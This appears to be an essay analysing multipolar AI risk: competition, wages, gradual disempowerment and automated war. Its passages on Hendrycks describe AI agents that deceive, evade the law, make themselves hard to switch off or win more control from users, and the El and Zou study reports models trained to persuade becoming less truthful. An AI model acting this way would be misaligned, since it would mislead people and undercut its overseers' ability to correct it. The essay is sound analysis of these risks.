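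Christiano had already developed a more general form of this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses. The second player can't have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method. Applied to AI, the assumption is that people can copy whatever strategy best gains influence and later use that influence for what they care about. A ruthless AI would then have no lasting advantage over an equally capable AI that worked for people.

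In an argument that Christiano credits to Jessica Taylor, an unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 percent. The humans divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI and the same ability to gain more. All 100 competitors are in the same position, so each has the same expected share, and humanity should keep about 99 percent on average.

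The argument assumes that people have AI that is as capable as the unaligned system and willing to work for them. Christiano regarded alignment as the most obvious way this assumption could fail. It could also fail if people insist on understanding every plan before they approve it, because they would have to reject strategies that were too complicated for them. Some people also need to spend their gains soon. A family that needs food this year can't invest all its income for the next century, as a machine might.

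Taylor's argument faces another difficulty when competition destroys what people are competing for, because it is about games in which the total prize is fixed. It may show that people would keep their share of the world's resources, but not that the air would stay breathable. A large share should help people protect the air, but only if they can make the other owners stop polluting it, and that takes an agreement rather than a better business strategy.

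### Critch's reply

Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees, and that owners might knowingly accept less of it. In his example, a board meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct the AI's decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. The boards of competing companies are then in a prisoner's dilemma, even though their AIs mostly do as they are told. Each board would like all the others to keep meeting, but none wants to be the only one that does, and antitrust law makes it harder for them to agree.

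He also described how the problem could spread between countries. Some businesses in one country care only about growth, and they make that country more productive. A rival country then copies them or invests in them to keep up. Each change is too small to alarm either government, but the businesses eventually become too powerful to control.

Christiano asked why businesses that care only about growth would beat businesses that want people to flourish but also reinvest their profits. Critch answered that groups with simple, shared values cooperate more easily, an idea he credited to the researcher Wei Dai. Christiano pointed out that the firms in the story are competitors. An American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would usually lose money, so competition wouldn't favour such cooperation. When he asked for a concrete example, Critch suggested that two monopolies might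 agree to charge each other less. But two companies that served their shareholders could make the same deal, so the example doesn't explain why shareholders would lose out.

Carl Shulman, who worked on the race model in *Racing to the Precipice*, added that governments would have to fail as well. He argued that the leading powers already regulate companies for much less serious reasons than extinction, and that only a few of them would have to agree to force a slowdown. An AI adviser that was even roughly honest would tell their leaders that they were about to die. Critch was less confident. He saw at least a 10 percent chance that two or more cultures would compete their way to extinction this century by giving up control of AI, and at most about a 3 percent chance of a takeover by a single power. These are personal estimates, and no one in the exchange derived them from a model.

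Christiano is more convincing about the story as Critch first told it. Its final steps require AI systems that disregard their owners' most basic interests, and Critch never gave a convincing account of how well-aligned firms would reach that point. But the story of the board meetings is a real difficulty for Christiano, because people can give up control through an instruction that the AI follows faithfully. Their disagreement about the resulting system is mostly about how to use the word "aligned". Christiano would call the system misaligned, while Critch would say that it is aligned well enough for its owners to keep using it.

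The rest of the disagreement is about how much a company loses by keeping people in control. If a board can check a month of decisions in an afternoon, a careful company loses very little, and a modest tax or regulation could make up the difference. If a proper check takes weeks while competitors make thousands of deals a day, few companies could afford to do it unless their competitors did too. Nobody knows which case future AI systems will be closer to. Better alignment research should reduce the loss, because owners would have less to check. So the two approaches are less opposed than the argument between Critch and Christiano can make them seem.

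### What competition selects for

If the firms or societies that look after people grow more slowly than those that don't, people can lose out without anyone wanting them to. Nick Bostrom explored this in a 2004 essay, "The Future of Human Evolution". In one of his scenarios, minds that run on computers hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs, until the economy is thriving but nobody is conscious. In another, people are still conscious but do nothing except work, because jokes, music and friendship cost more than they earn. Bostrom used these scenarios to argue that evolution has no built-in tendency to preserve what people value. He thought that in some conditions the only remedy would be a worldwide policy that changed which kinds of beings succeed.

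Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies similar reasoning to AI agents. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. He starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

- **Variation:** individuals differ from one another. AI agents will differ because companies, armies and private users want them for different purposes.
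- **Retention:** later versions resemble earlier ones. Developers reuse code, training data and designs, and an AI may also imitate another AI.
- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread faster than others. A company that sees a rival's agent doing well will buy it or copy it.

Selection can work quickly on software. If a tenth of the agents in use have a trait that makes them spread 10 percent faster than the rest in each generation, they will make up half of all agents after about 23 generations. That would take nearly six centuries with human generations of 25 years, but less than two years if firms replaced their agents every month.

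Hendrycks expects the traits that spread faster to be selfish. He calls an agent selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own kind at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. He compares such agents to male lions, which often kill cubs fathered by other males. The mothers then mate again sooner, so the behaviour can spread without the lions understanding genetics.

An agent that follows weaker rules might be more successful in business. Hendrycks contrasts an agent that must never break the law with one that must only avoid getting caught. The second agent has all the options of the first, plus some that will occasionally be profitable. If it uses them well, its owner will earn more, and other companies will want an agent like it. Hendrycks adds that agents may spread further if they make themselves hard to switch off or persuade their users to trust them with more decisions.

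The obvious objection is that people choose which AI systems to build and buy. Farmers have bred cattle for docility, even though aggressive cattle might do better in the wild. Lewontin's conditions show only that selection will happen, not which traits it will favour. In one of Hendrycks's own examples, web browsers vary, inherit features and compete for users. Because users did the selecting, browsers became more useful, and Chrome displaced slower and less secure ones.

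Hendrycks accepts that people will at first choose which AI agents to use, but he thinks competition will limit their choices. A company may prefer a more cautious agent but be unable to use it and stay competitive. He also expects people to check an agent less as it builds a good record, and eventually AI systems may design their own successors. People would then have little influence over the result. Even before that, buyers can judge agents only by what they see, so an agent that merely appears useful can spread as well as one that is.

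MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that competition between firms has lowered prices and competition between ideas has often favoured the truth. In an open market for AI models, they expect users to prefer honest and reliable ones. But they also expect rapid growth to reward countries and companies that take shortcuts on safety or ethics. These actors could gain power by growing faster, and more careful ones might lower their standards to keep up. The values of those in power could therefore change even if every careful actor survived.

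Buyers' choices are a good safeguard against harms that buyers can see and that fall on them. Someone whose browser keeps crashing can switch to another, but a company may be happy with an AI agent that misleads a regulator, since the damage falls on people who had no part in the purchase. Hendrycks's argument is strongest for cases like the AI agent, and much weaker as a prediction about AI systems in general.

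### How much a small disadvantage matters

A society that looks after its people may grow more slowly. Suppose two blocs begin with economies of the same size. One grows by 30 percent a year, while the other grows by 25 percent because it spends more on its people. These rates are far above anything large economies have achieved and would probably require AI and robots to do most of the work. The ratio of the first economy to the second rises by 4 percent each year, because 1.30 ÷ 1.25 = 1.04. After 20 years, the first economy is about 2.2 times as large as the second (1.04²⁰ ≈ 2.2).

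The slower bloc is still 87 times as rich as when it started, and it is as large as the faster bloc was three years earlier. Its share of their combined economy has fallen from 50 percent to 31 percent. The faster bloc would need almost 59 years from the start to become ten times as large as the slower one. If nobody can take the slower bloc's property, its people are much better off than before and have little reason to regret the slower growth.

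The gap is smaller still if the cost of looking after people doesn't rise with the economy. Suppose the slower bloc spends a fixed sum each year, enough to reduce its growth from 30 to 25 percent in the first year. That sum soon becomes trivial relative to its economy. After 20 years the bloc is 159 times its original size, compared with 190 for its rival, and the rival can never become more than 1.2 times as large as the bloc. The cost of food and shelter might stay nearly fixed. But people usually want better health care and housing as they get richer, so the real cost would probably rise somewhat.

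Christiano made a similar point to Critch. He estimated that if most people saved 99 percent of their income and one person saved 95 percent, that person's share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to saving, the fall would be a little under a third. He also noted that governments already transfer more than this through taxes, and that wars usually redistribute wealth much faster.

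The gap might still matter because of war. If the faster bloc can turn a 2.2-to-1 economic lead into a military victory, the slower bloc could lose everything, however rich it has become. Even the prospect of defeat could lead it to spend less on its people. The gap also matters if some resources go permanently to whoever claims them first. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of space, where a country with a temporary lead could claim asteroids and other resources and use them to dominate the others without fighting. If both blocs bid for the same limited supply of land or energy, the richer one can buy more of it. A bloc with 31 percent of the money can probably still feed its people, but one with a thousandth of a percent might not be able to.

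So a small growth disadvantage is a weak reason to expect people to disappear, unless it combines with insecure property or lasts for a very long time. This supports Christiano's view that looking after people is cheap compared with the wealth AI could create. It doesn't answer Critch's worry about companies that stop checking their AI systems, because the wealth could then end up controlled by something that won't spend it on people.

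### Does competition make AI less honest?

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou of Stanford University tested whether training AI to win over an audience would also make it less truthful. The title refers to "Meditations on Moloch", a 2014 essay by Scott Alexander about systems that everyone dislikes but nobody can leave. El and Zou had two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories.

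For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote competing messages. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 people with different life stories, who explained what they thought and chose the message they preferred. El and Zou trained the first model to write more like the winners. In a second version, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the 20 people thought. They tested each model on 1,024 new items per task and used GPT-4o to look for false claims and other harmful content. They instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

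The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem, before and after training with text feedback.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populism in elections | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
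| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Nine of the ten rates went up. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news article said at least 78. The trained models were also more persuasive. Qwen beat its untrained version in about 57.5 percent of the social media contests, and Llama beat its untrained version in about 56 percent of the sales contests. When real people judged, they preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent.

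Many of the percentage increases reflect small absolute changes. Qwen's rate of misrepresentation in sales rose by 40 percent, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 13. Its rate of disinformation on social media nearly tripled, which is harder to dismiss. The abstract also pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent increase in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 percent increased deceptive marketing by only 5.7 percent, which is well within the variation between repeated checks. The other method increased deceptive marketing by 14 percent and sales by slightly less than 6.3 percent.

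It is also unclear whether the models won by being dishonest. Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation, and Qwen misrepresented products more often even though its sales pitches hardly improved. The test with real people showed that they liked the trained model's pitches, but not that they liked the false parts. The models may have learned a livelier style that appeals to readers and, as a side effect, produces more invented details.

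El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people who had an age, income and level of education but no life story. The trained models again won more often. Populism rose by an average of 19 percent and misrepresentation by 18 percent. But disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. So the effect on honesty depends partly on who is judging, as one would expect if a model learns to please a particular audience.

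The experiment is also an imperfect test of competition. Both messages in each training contest came from the same model, and El and Zou didn't compare a market of many sellers with a market of one. A monopolist that wanted to sell more could train its AI the same way. Competition may give companies a stronger reason to do so, but the experiment doesn't measure that. The simulated customers also couldn't look up a claim, return a faulty product or refuse to buy from the same seller again. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish invented information and so reduce the problem.

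Even so, the results count against the idea that customers will always choose honest AI. These audiences chose freely, and their choices made most kinds of dishonesty a little more common, probably because they couldn't tell which claims were false. El and Zou also point out that AI assistants may soon do much of the buying. Sellers would then train their systems to persuade other AI systems, much as firms in the Production Web negotiate with one another. That would also make simulated customers a more realistic test.

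When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on election messages, OpenAI's system rejected the job because of its subject. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media. A large supplier can stop some of this competition by applying the same rule to all its customers, but those customers can switch to open-weight models, like those El and Zou used for their main experiments.

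## What happens to wages, ownership and political influence

If competition leads firms to automate most work, the effect on everyone else depends first on wages, the main income of most households. Automation has usually raised wages, because machines took over some tasks and made workers more productive at the rest. Barnett (2025) writes in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that this record has led most economists to expect automation to create at least as many opportunities as it destroys. But if machines could do every job, workers would have no other work to move into. The economy could then grow enormously while pay fell.

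### A simple wage model

Imagine an economy that makes everything from land and labour. Machines can do anything people can, so total labour, *N*, is the work of people and machines added together. Nobody can make more land, so its quantity stays at 1. Output is

*Y* = *A* × land⁰·³ × *N*⁰·⁷,

where *A* is productivity and starts at 1. Landowners get 30 percent of output as rent, and labour gets the other 70 percent. Each unit of labour earns what one more unit would add to output, which is 0.7 × *A* ÷ *N*⁰·³. People supply 1 unit throughout, and machines supply the rest.

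| | Output | People's wages | Land rent | Machine owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only (*N* = 1) | 1 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Some machines (*N* = 10) | 5.0 | 0.35 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Many machines (*N* = 100) | 25.1 | 0.18 | 7.5 | 17.4 |
| Many machines, and productivity four times as high | 100.5 | 0.70 | 30.1 | 69.6 |

When total labour rises from 1 to 100, output rises only about 25 times, because each extra machine has less land to work with. The last machine adds much less than the first, and no employer will pay a person more than it costs to use a machine that does the same work. Wages therefore fall by three quarters, from 0.70 to 0.18, while rent rises from 0.3 to 7.5.

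A fourfold gain in productivity, which is plausible if AI can do research, would restore the wage. Each further tenfold increase in total labour would require productivity to double again to keep the wage there. The fourfold gain would also raise rent fourfold. Before the machines arrived, people's combined wages would have covered the rent on all the land more than twice over. Afterwards they would cover about 2 percent of it, with or without the gain in productivity. A family might be able to buy as many factory goods as before but be unable to afford a home.

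These results depend heavily on how much production relies on resources in fixed supply, such as land. If landowners received 10 percent of output instead of 30, the same machines would lower the wage by 37 percent, and a productivity gain of 58 percent would restore it.

The model also leaves out the cost of building and running machines, which sets a floor under wages. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, concludes that wages after AGI would settle at the value of the computing power required to do the same work. If chips and electricity costing a dollar a day can do a clerk's job, the clerk can't expect to earn much more than that, so the floor could be lower than the cost of food.

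### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) derive a more general version of the formula above for an economy with a fixed resource. Their main model has no such resource and focuses on the transition. They divide all work into small tasks that differ in complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computing power a machine needs for each task. As computing improves, machines can do more complex tasks.

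While some tasks still need people, automation can raise wages. Suppose a clinic automates everything except examining patients. It can now treat many more people, so it will pay more to hire examiners. But the workers who used to keep its records may train as examiners, which pushes pay down. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes this as a race between automation, which tends to lower wages, and investment in equipment that makes the remaining workers more valuable.

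Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of this race:

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows by 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
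| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail of harder ones | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

With the starting values, the wage falls by nearly two thirds in a collapse, from about 1.4 to 0.5. In the baseline AGI scenario it then stays at 0.5 while output grows by 18 percent a year. Without a fixed resource, extra machines don't reduce what a worker can produce, so the wage stops falling. But they don't raise the wage either, because no tasks are left that only people can do.

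In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, wages rise forever. If they add a resource in fixed supply that earns a tenth of output, wages peak after about 10 years. If they instead let AI automate research, productivity can grow fast enough to raise wages again, even after a collapse. They expect both effects to matter but don't model them together, so the long-run direction of wages remains open.

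Average wages could also mask large differences in pay. Korinek and Suh find that if workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of very capable people could earn more and more while most people's pay collapses. Society might also reserve some jobs for humans, such as judge or priest, even when machines could do them. Enough of these jobs would keep wages growing, though they seem unlikely to employ most people.

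### What employment figures show so far

The best-known evidence of AI's effect on jobs comes from American payroll records studied by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues. In an August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported no widespread displacement, but found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers (*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*).

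Other writers sometimes overstate this research. *Position*, a paper on taxing AI (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), reports an earlier version of it as a 16 percent rise in unemployment. But the Stanford economists measured employment relative to less exposed workers, rather than unemployment. Such a gap can grow when companies hire fewer beginners without dismissing anyone, and those beginners may find other work. Higher interest rates or a correction after the pandemic hiring boom might also explain some of the gap, since both affected software companies, where many exposed jobs are.

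These figures don't yet distinguish between Korinek and Suh's scenarios. Young workers in exposed jobs would probably suffer first if wages were about to collapse, but they would also suffer in an ordinary adjustment that ended well. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, according to Time's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* The Stanford gap is much smaller and covers only the youngest workers.

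A large fall in labour's share of national income would be a clearer warning. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts that share at around 60 percent in the United States for more than a century. In the wage model, people's share falls from 70 percent to less than 1 percent. Even when labour's share is stable over a century, particular workers can fare very badly for decades. Irwin and colleagues point to "Engel's Pause" in Britain, from about 1790 to 1830, when real wages stagnated although output per worker rose quickly.

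### Whether owning capital would protect people

Falling wages would matter much less to people who owned the land and the machines. In the wage model, a population that shared ownership of both equally would be 25 times richer. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse, perhaps below subsistence, but they expect income from other sources, such as investments, to leave most people better off overall. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in this conclusion.

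Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* that owning everything at the start wouldn't keep people in charge. He compares humanity to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, so they were well placed to own the new factories. Yet within 100 to 200 years they became a minor force in industrial countries, even where nobody overthrew them.

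Millidge thinks landed aristocrats lost their position partly because the most valuable assets changed from farmland to factories and railways. Humans could make the same mistake by holding on to today's assets. Buying a little of everything would help but is difficult. An index fund holds established companies, while much of the growth in a technological revolution comes from new ones, some of which need little money from outside investors. Owners may also have little control over what they own. Shareholders already know less about a company than its managers do, and they would know even less about one that AI systems ran at great speed.

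The wage model seems to imply the opposite, since its landowners do extremely well. The cases differ because factories needed far less land than farms to produce the same value, which made land less important. Korinek and Suh say it is hard to predict which scarce resource will matter most after AGI. It could be chips at first, and minerals or energy later. People who owned that resource would fare like the landowners in the model, while the rest might fare more like the aristocrats.

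Millidge also argues that if existing owners lose even 1 percent of the value to newcomers in each round of growth, their share of the economy will keep shrinking. At that rate, however, it would take 69 rounds for their share to halve. If the economy doubled in each round, they would then own half of an economy about 600 billion billion times as large. The loss in each round would have to be much bigger to matter, and Millidge thinks it would be. He estimates that incumbents probably capture less than half of the value today, and concludes that a few rounds would dilute the original owners' power almost entirely. If their share halved in each round, it would fall below 1 percent after seven rounds, though their wealth would stay the same if the economy also doubled each time.

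An AI that faithfully ran a factory for its human owners would keep nothing for itself, unlike the industrialists, who were different people from the aristocrats and kept their profits. One commenter on Millidge's essay makes this point, which resembles Christiano's argument that people with equally capable, aligned AI should be able to keep their share of the world. Millidge's argument is strongest if AI agents can own property or quietly divert it, and he wants to prevent AI systems from becoming independent enough to do so. He also expects most people to live much better than today even as their share shrinks, so he is warning more about losing power than about poverty.

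Poverty is a more immediate problem for people who have little capital. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect full automation to produce ever-increasing inequality among humans. They think capital's need for workers limited the concentration of wealth in the past, contrary to the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tended to concentrate without limit. When there are more hammers than hands to use them, hammers lose value and workers' hands gain it. If machines could do the work of hands, this limit would disappear, and the families that saved most patiently and invested most cleverly would become increasingly richer than everyone else.

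### Shares, taxes and transfers

Governments could give everyone shares in a national fund, tax the owners and send people the money, or do both. This need not cost much. In the wage model, raising people's income from 0.18 back to 0.70 would take about 2 percent of output, or 7 percent of land rent. A tax on land also does little harm to production, because landowners can't reduce the supply of land in response.

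Existing tax systems would struggle to collect the money, since they rely heavily on wages. Irwin and colleagues use a formula by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from taxes on labour, as a share of national income:

(1 − *α*) ÷ (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*)),

where *α* is capital's share of income and *ε* measures how strongly taxable work shrinks as taxes rise. If *ε* is 1 and labour gets 60 percent of income, the maximum is 37.5 percent. If labour's share falls to 10 percent, the maximum is about 9 percent.

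Irwin and colleagues want researchers to study a "token tax", a surcharge on the use of AI. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models process, and companies already count them to bill customers. With a 10 percent tax, a consumer service that uses a dollar's worth of tokens would owe ten cents. The country where people use the AI would collect the tax, so a country without AI companies could still benefit. Collecting it there would also make it harder for companies to avoid tax by moving their profits abroad.

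The token tax would miss people who run open-weight models on their own computers, because they don't buy tokens. Irwin and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. They would also exempt AI sales between businesses, to avoid discouraging investment. That may be sensible while people remain the main consumers, but the tax would raise little in an economy where automated firms mostly trade with each other.

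Trammell and Patel favour a global progressive tax on capital. According to Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), they call it "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality. In that reply, the economist Brian Albrecht argues that their essay conflates several questions, including how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. But if capital can move, a country that taxes it heavily still risks losing some of it to a country that doesn't.

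Even a government that can afford to support its people may choose not to. If it pays everyone's income, it can threaten to stop, and people who no longer work can't strike in response. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think redistribution could solve an economic problem but create a political one, because citizens would depend on a state that doesn't need them.

### States that don't need their people

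Kulveit and colleagues call the wider process gradual disempowerment, meaning the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture. They argue that governments serve people partly because people deliberately press them to, through elections and protests, and partly because governments need people to work, pay taxes, fight and carry out orders. This dependence is easy to overlook because no state has ever been without it.

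Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers' need for money and soldiers helped make states more responsive. A government that wants a productive workforce has to educate it, and educated people may then demand a say in how they are governed. Kulveit and colleagues think something like this helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies about two generations after their autocratic governments began investing in education. A government that got its revenue from taxes on AI would have less reason to invest in education.

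Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Even a dictator has to keep enough armed people on his side, and they have families and friends among the population. Automated police and armies could remove that check, and better surveillance could help a government stop a revolt before it began.

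People could lose political influence without a dictator taking power. Elected politicians might ask AI systems what laws to pass, then how to write them, and eventually what existing laws mean. Taxpayers might welcome the savings, and crime might fall. Meanwhile, companies that profited from automation could lobby against limits on it, and AI systems could produce most of the news and entertainment that shape how people vote. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people stay comfortable but lose their influence, and a worse one in which they can't secure even basic necessities.

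Voting may protect people more than this argument implies. Retired people in rich democracies mostly don't work or fight, yet governments spend large sums on them, largely because they vote. This suggests that people can keep political influence after they stop being economically useful. But retired people live among workers who expect to retire themselves and who would object if the state abandoned their parents. It is less clear how well voting would protect people if nearly everyone were in the position of retired people and machines ran the police.

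### The comparison with oil states

Oil-funded governments, which political scientists call rentier states, are the nearest existing example of governments that don't need their people's taxes. Kulveit and colleagues say such governments are more independent of their citizens and can use their wealth to keep the elite and the army loyal. Saudi Arabia fits this description fairly well, since its citizens pay no income tax and it has no elected national parliament.

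But oil money doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it began producing oil in 1971, and it remains one. It saves much of the revenue in a public fund and still taxes its people heavily. Botswana has relied on diamonds for decades and has held competitive elections since independence in 1966. In 2024 its voters removed the party that had governed since then, and it left office peacefully.

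The statistical evidence is also mixed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with authoritarian government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that growing dependence on oil or minerals did not generally make them less democratic. The results may differ partly because some countries were already authoritarian when they found oil.

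Undemocratic governments can also treat their citizens well. The Gulf monarchies spend heavily on health care, education and public jobs for their citizens. Irwin and colleagues write that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. The Gulf monarchies are much less generous to foreign workers, who make up most of the population in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. So these states favour the people they recognise as members, even though they need the foreigners' labour more.

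Alaska offers a more encouraging model. Since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. Voters care about the dividend enough that cutting it is politically risky, but the governor still halved it during a budget crisis in 2016, and it has been a subject of political dispute ever since. A dividend gives people a claim on the money only as long as they have enough influence to defend it.

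The good cases suggest that the institutions a country has before the money arrives matter a great deal. That is reassuring for today's democracies, which would already have courts, parties and elections when advanced AI arrives. However, even the richest oil state needs human soldiers, police and officials, and its rulers have reason to fear a revolt. In a state with advanced AI, neither might be true. The oil states are therefore good evidence that democracy can survive losing the link between taxes and representation, but they provide little evidence about whether it can survive when rulers also no longer need human soldiers and officials.

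### What rivalry adds

Rivalry between states has sometimes helped ordinary people, because states that needed large armies and productive workers had to offer them something in return. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, towards the end of a war that had required millions of them to fight. If machines did the fighting and the work, the same rivalry would push governments to spend on machines. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation to fall behind those that give more power to AI.

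Each government may then fear that sharing will slow it down. Whether it does depends on how the government shares. Korinek and Suh consider a government that protects wages by limiting automation. In their baseline AGI scenario, the government leaves automation alone for 14 years and then slows it enough to keep wages growing. The country loses little output at first, but eventually gives up almost all of the output it could have had. A government with a serious rival is unlikely to accept that loss.

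Transfers are far cheaper. A country that gave up 2 percent of its output, as in the wage model, would hardly fall behind. Even a bloc growing at 30 percent a year would take decades to get far ahead of one growing at 25 percent. But a government that thinks a small lead could be decisive may be reluctant to give up even 2 percent. It may also worry that companies will move to a rival with lower taxes. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the AI superpowers might veto a token tax, since much of the revenue would go to other countries.

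Rivalry therefore makes it harder to protect people's jobs than their incomes. That is a problem if Kulveit and colleagues are right that people with an income but no job depend on the government's goodwill. A country could try to preserve both incomes and political influence by keeping humans in a few politically important positions, such as judges and military commanders, while automating the rest of the economy. This would cost less than protecting every job, but military commanders would be among those under the most pressure from a rival's faster machines.

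### Whether people would accept it

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks accounts of gradual disempowerment portray people as far too passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that they include only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out resistance that could slow or reverse it. People who lost their jobs or autonomy could form a movement against AI. Those whose livelihoods depended on AI could organise to defend it, and the two sides might come into open conflict.

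Such a conflict could begin before AI could replace most people. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to ruin them may act on that belief even if it is wrong. Jedlička calls such a sudden social break a "social singularity". He also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union, for example, might use its welfare systems to soften job losses, while the Chinese government might tighten its control of AI and public discussion of it. That casts doubt on the prediction that disempowerment would be the same everywhere.

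Jedlička's historical examples show that people resist, but they don't show that resistance works. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, failed to stop mechanisation, and so did the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. The British government sent troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Jedlička accepts that the direct effect of these revolts was often short-lived, and that today's protests are too small to halt the spread of AI.

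The American screenwriters' strike of 2023 is a more promising precedent. It won limits on how studios could use AI because the studios still needed the writers. Workers will lose this kind of leverage if AI becomes good enough to replace them, so resistance is likely to work best early, when the harm is still small and many people see no reason to resist. Jedlička points out that the workers now at risk are often highly skilled and may be good at organising. But an essay in The New Republic describes an experienced software engineer who no longer had to write code himself and seemed proud of it.

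Jedlička is probably right that a smooth decline with no serious opposition is unlikely. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that an automated security force could suppress a revolt, but that applies only once a state has such a force, and the backlash could come first. The backlash could lead to better laws and a fairer division of the gains, or to years of violence. A government that feared a foreign rival would have an extra reason to end the unrest by force instead of slowing down.

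## How automated forces could start a war nobody chose

Armed forces are under the same pressure to automate as companies, because a side that waits for people to approve each move may lose to a side that doesn't. Faster weapons leave commanders less time to decide, so they hand more decisions to machines. Before anyone can intervene, the machines may turn a mistake or a small clash into a war that neither government wanted. Rendall and colleagues expect a race for advanced AI to speed this process up.

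Suppose two countries' drones patrol a disputed strait, and each fleet answers any attack with 20 percent more force than it received. The tenth response would be about six times as strong as the first attack (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). The two governments would have ten days to talk before that point if each response took a day, but only 100 seconds if each took ten seconds. A country could make its drones wait for a person's approval, but the other side's drones would keep firing while they waited.

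The danger depends on how forcefully each side responds, as well as how fast. If both fleets responded with 20 percent less force than they received, the clash would fade at any speed. Even if one fleet responded with 20 percent more and the other with 20 percent less, the force would shrink slightly with each pair of responses, because 1.2 × 0.8 is 0.96. But a commander who thinks he will lose the strait if he holds back may not program his drones that way. If both sides choose to outdo each other, the fighting may escalate too fast for them to change their minds.

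### The flash war

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* includes a very short story about all-out war, "Flash War". Two countries build AI systems to watch each other's weapons, and each hopes the other will be less likely to attack if it knows it is being watched. In the first version, each system automatically retaliates against the enemy and its allies if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In the second version, people monitor the systems, with public orders to retaliate if they see an attack. One system wrongly reports an attack, the people follow their orders, and the resulting war again kills everyone.

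The people in the second version make no difference because everything they know about the attack comes from the system that has failed. People have stopped false alarms when they had other reasons to doubt them. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had found nothing. The system had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches.

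In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile system classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. Its crew had little information and about a minute to decide what to do. They shot down the jet, killing both airmen.

How much protection people provide depends on how many false alarms they catch. Suppose each power's system produces one convincing false alarm every ten years, and people catch 99 out of 100. Two powers would then start an accidental war about once in 500 years. If people had less time to decide and caught only 90 out of 100, an accidental war would start about once in 50 years, or once in 20 with five such powers. These figures are invented, but a country could in the same way keep people formally in charge and still lose most of the protection they provide.

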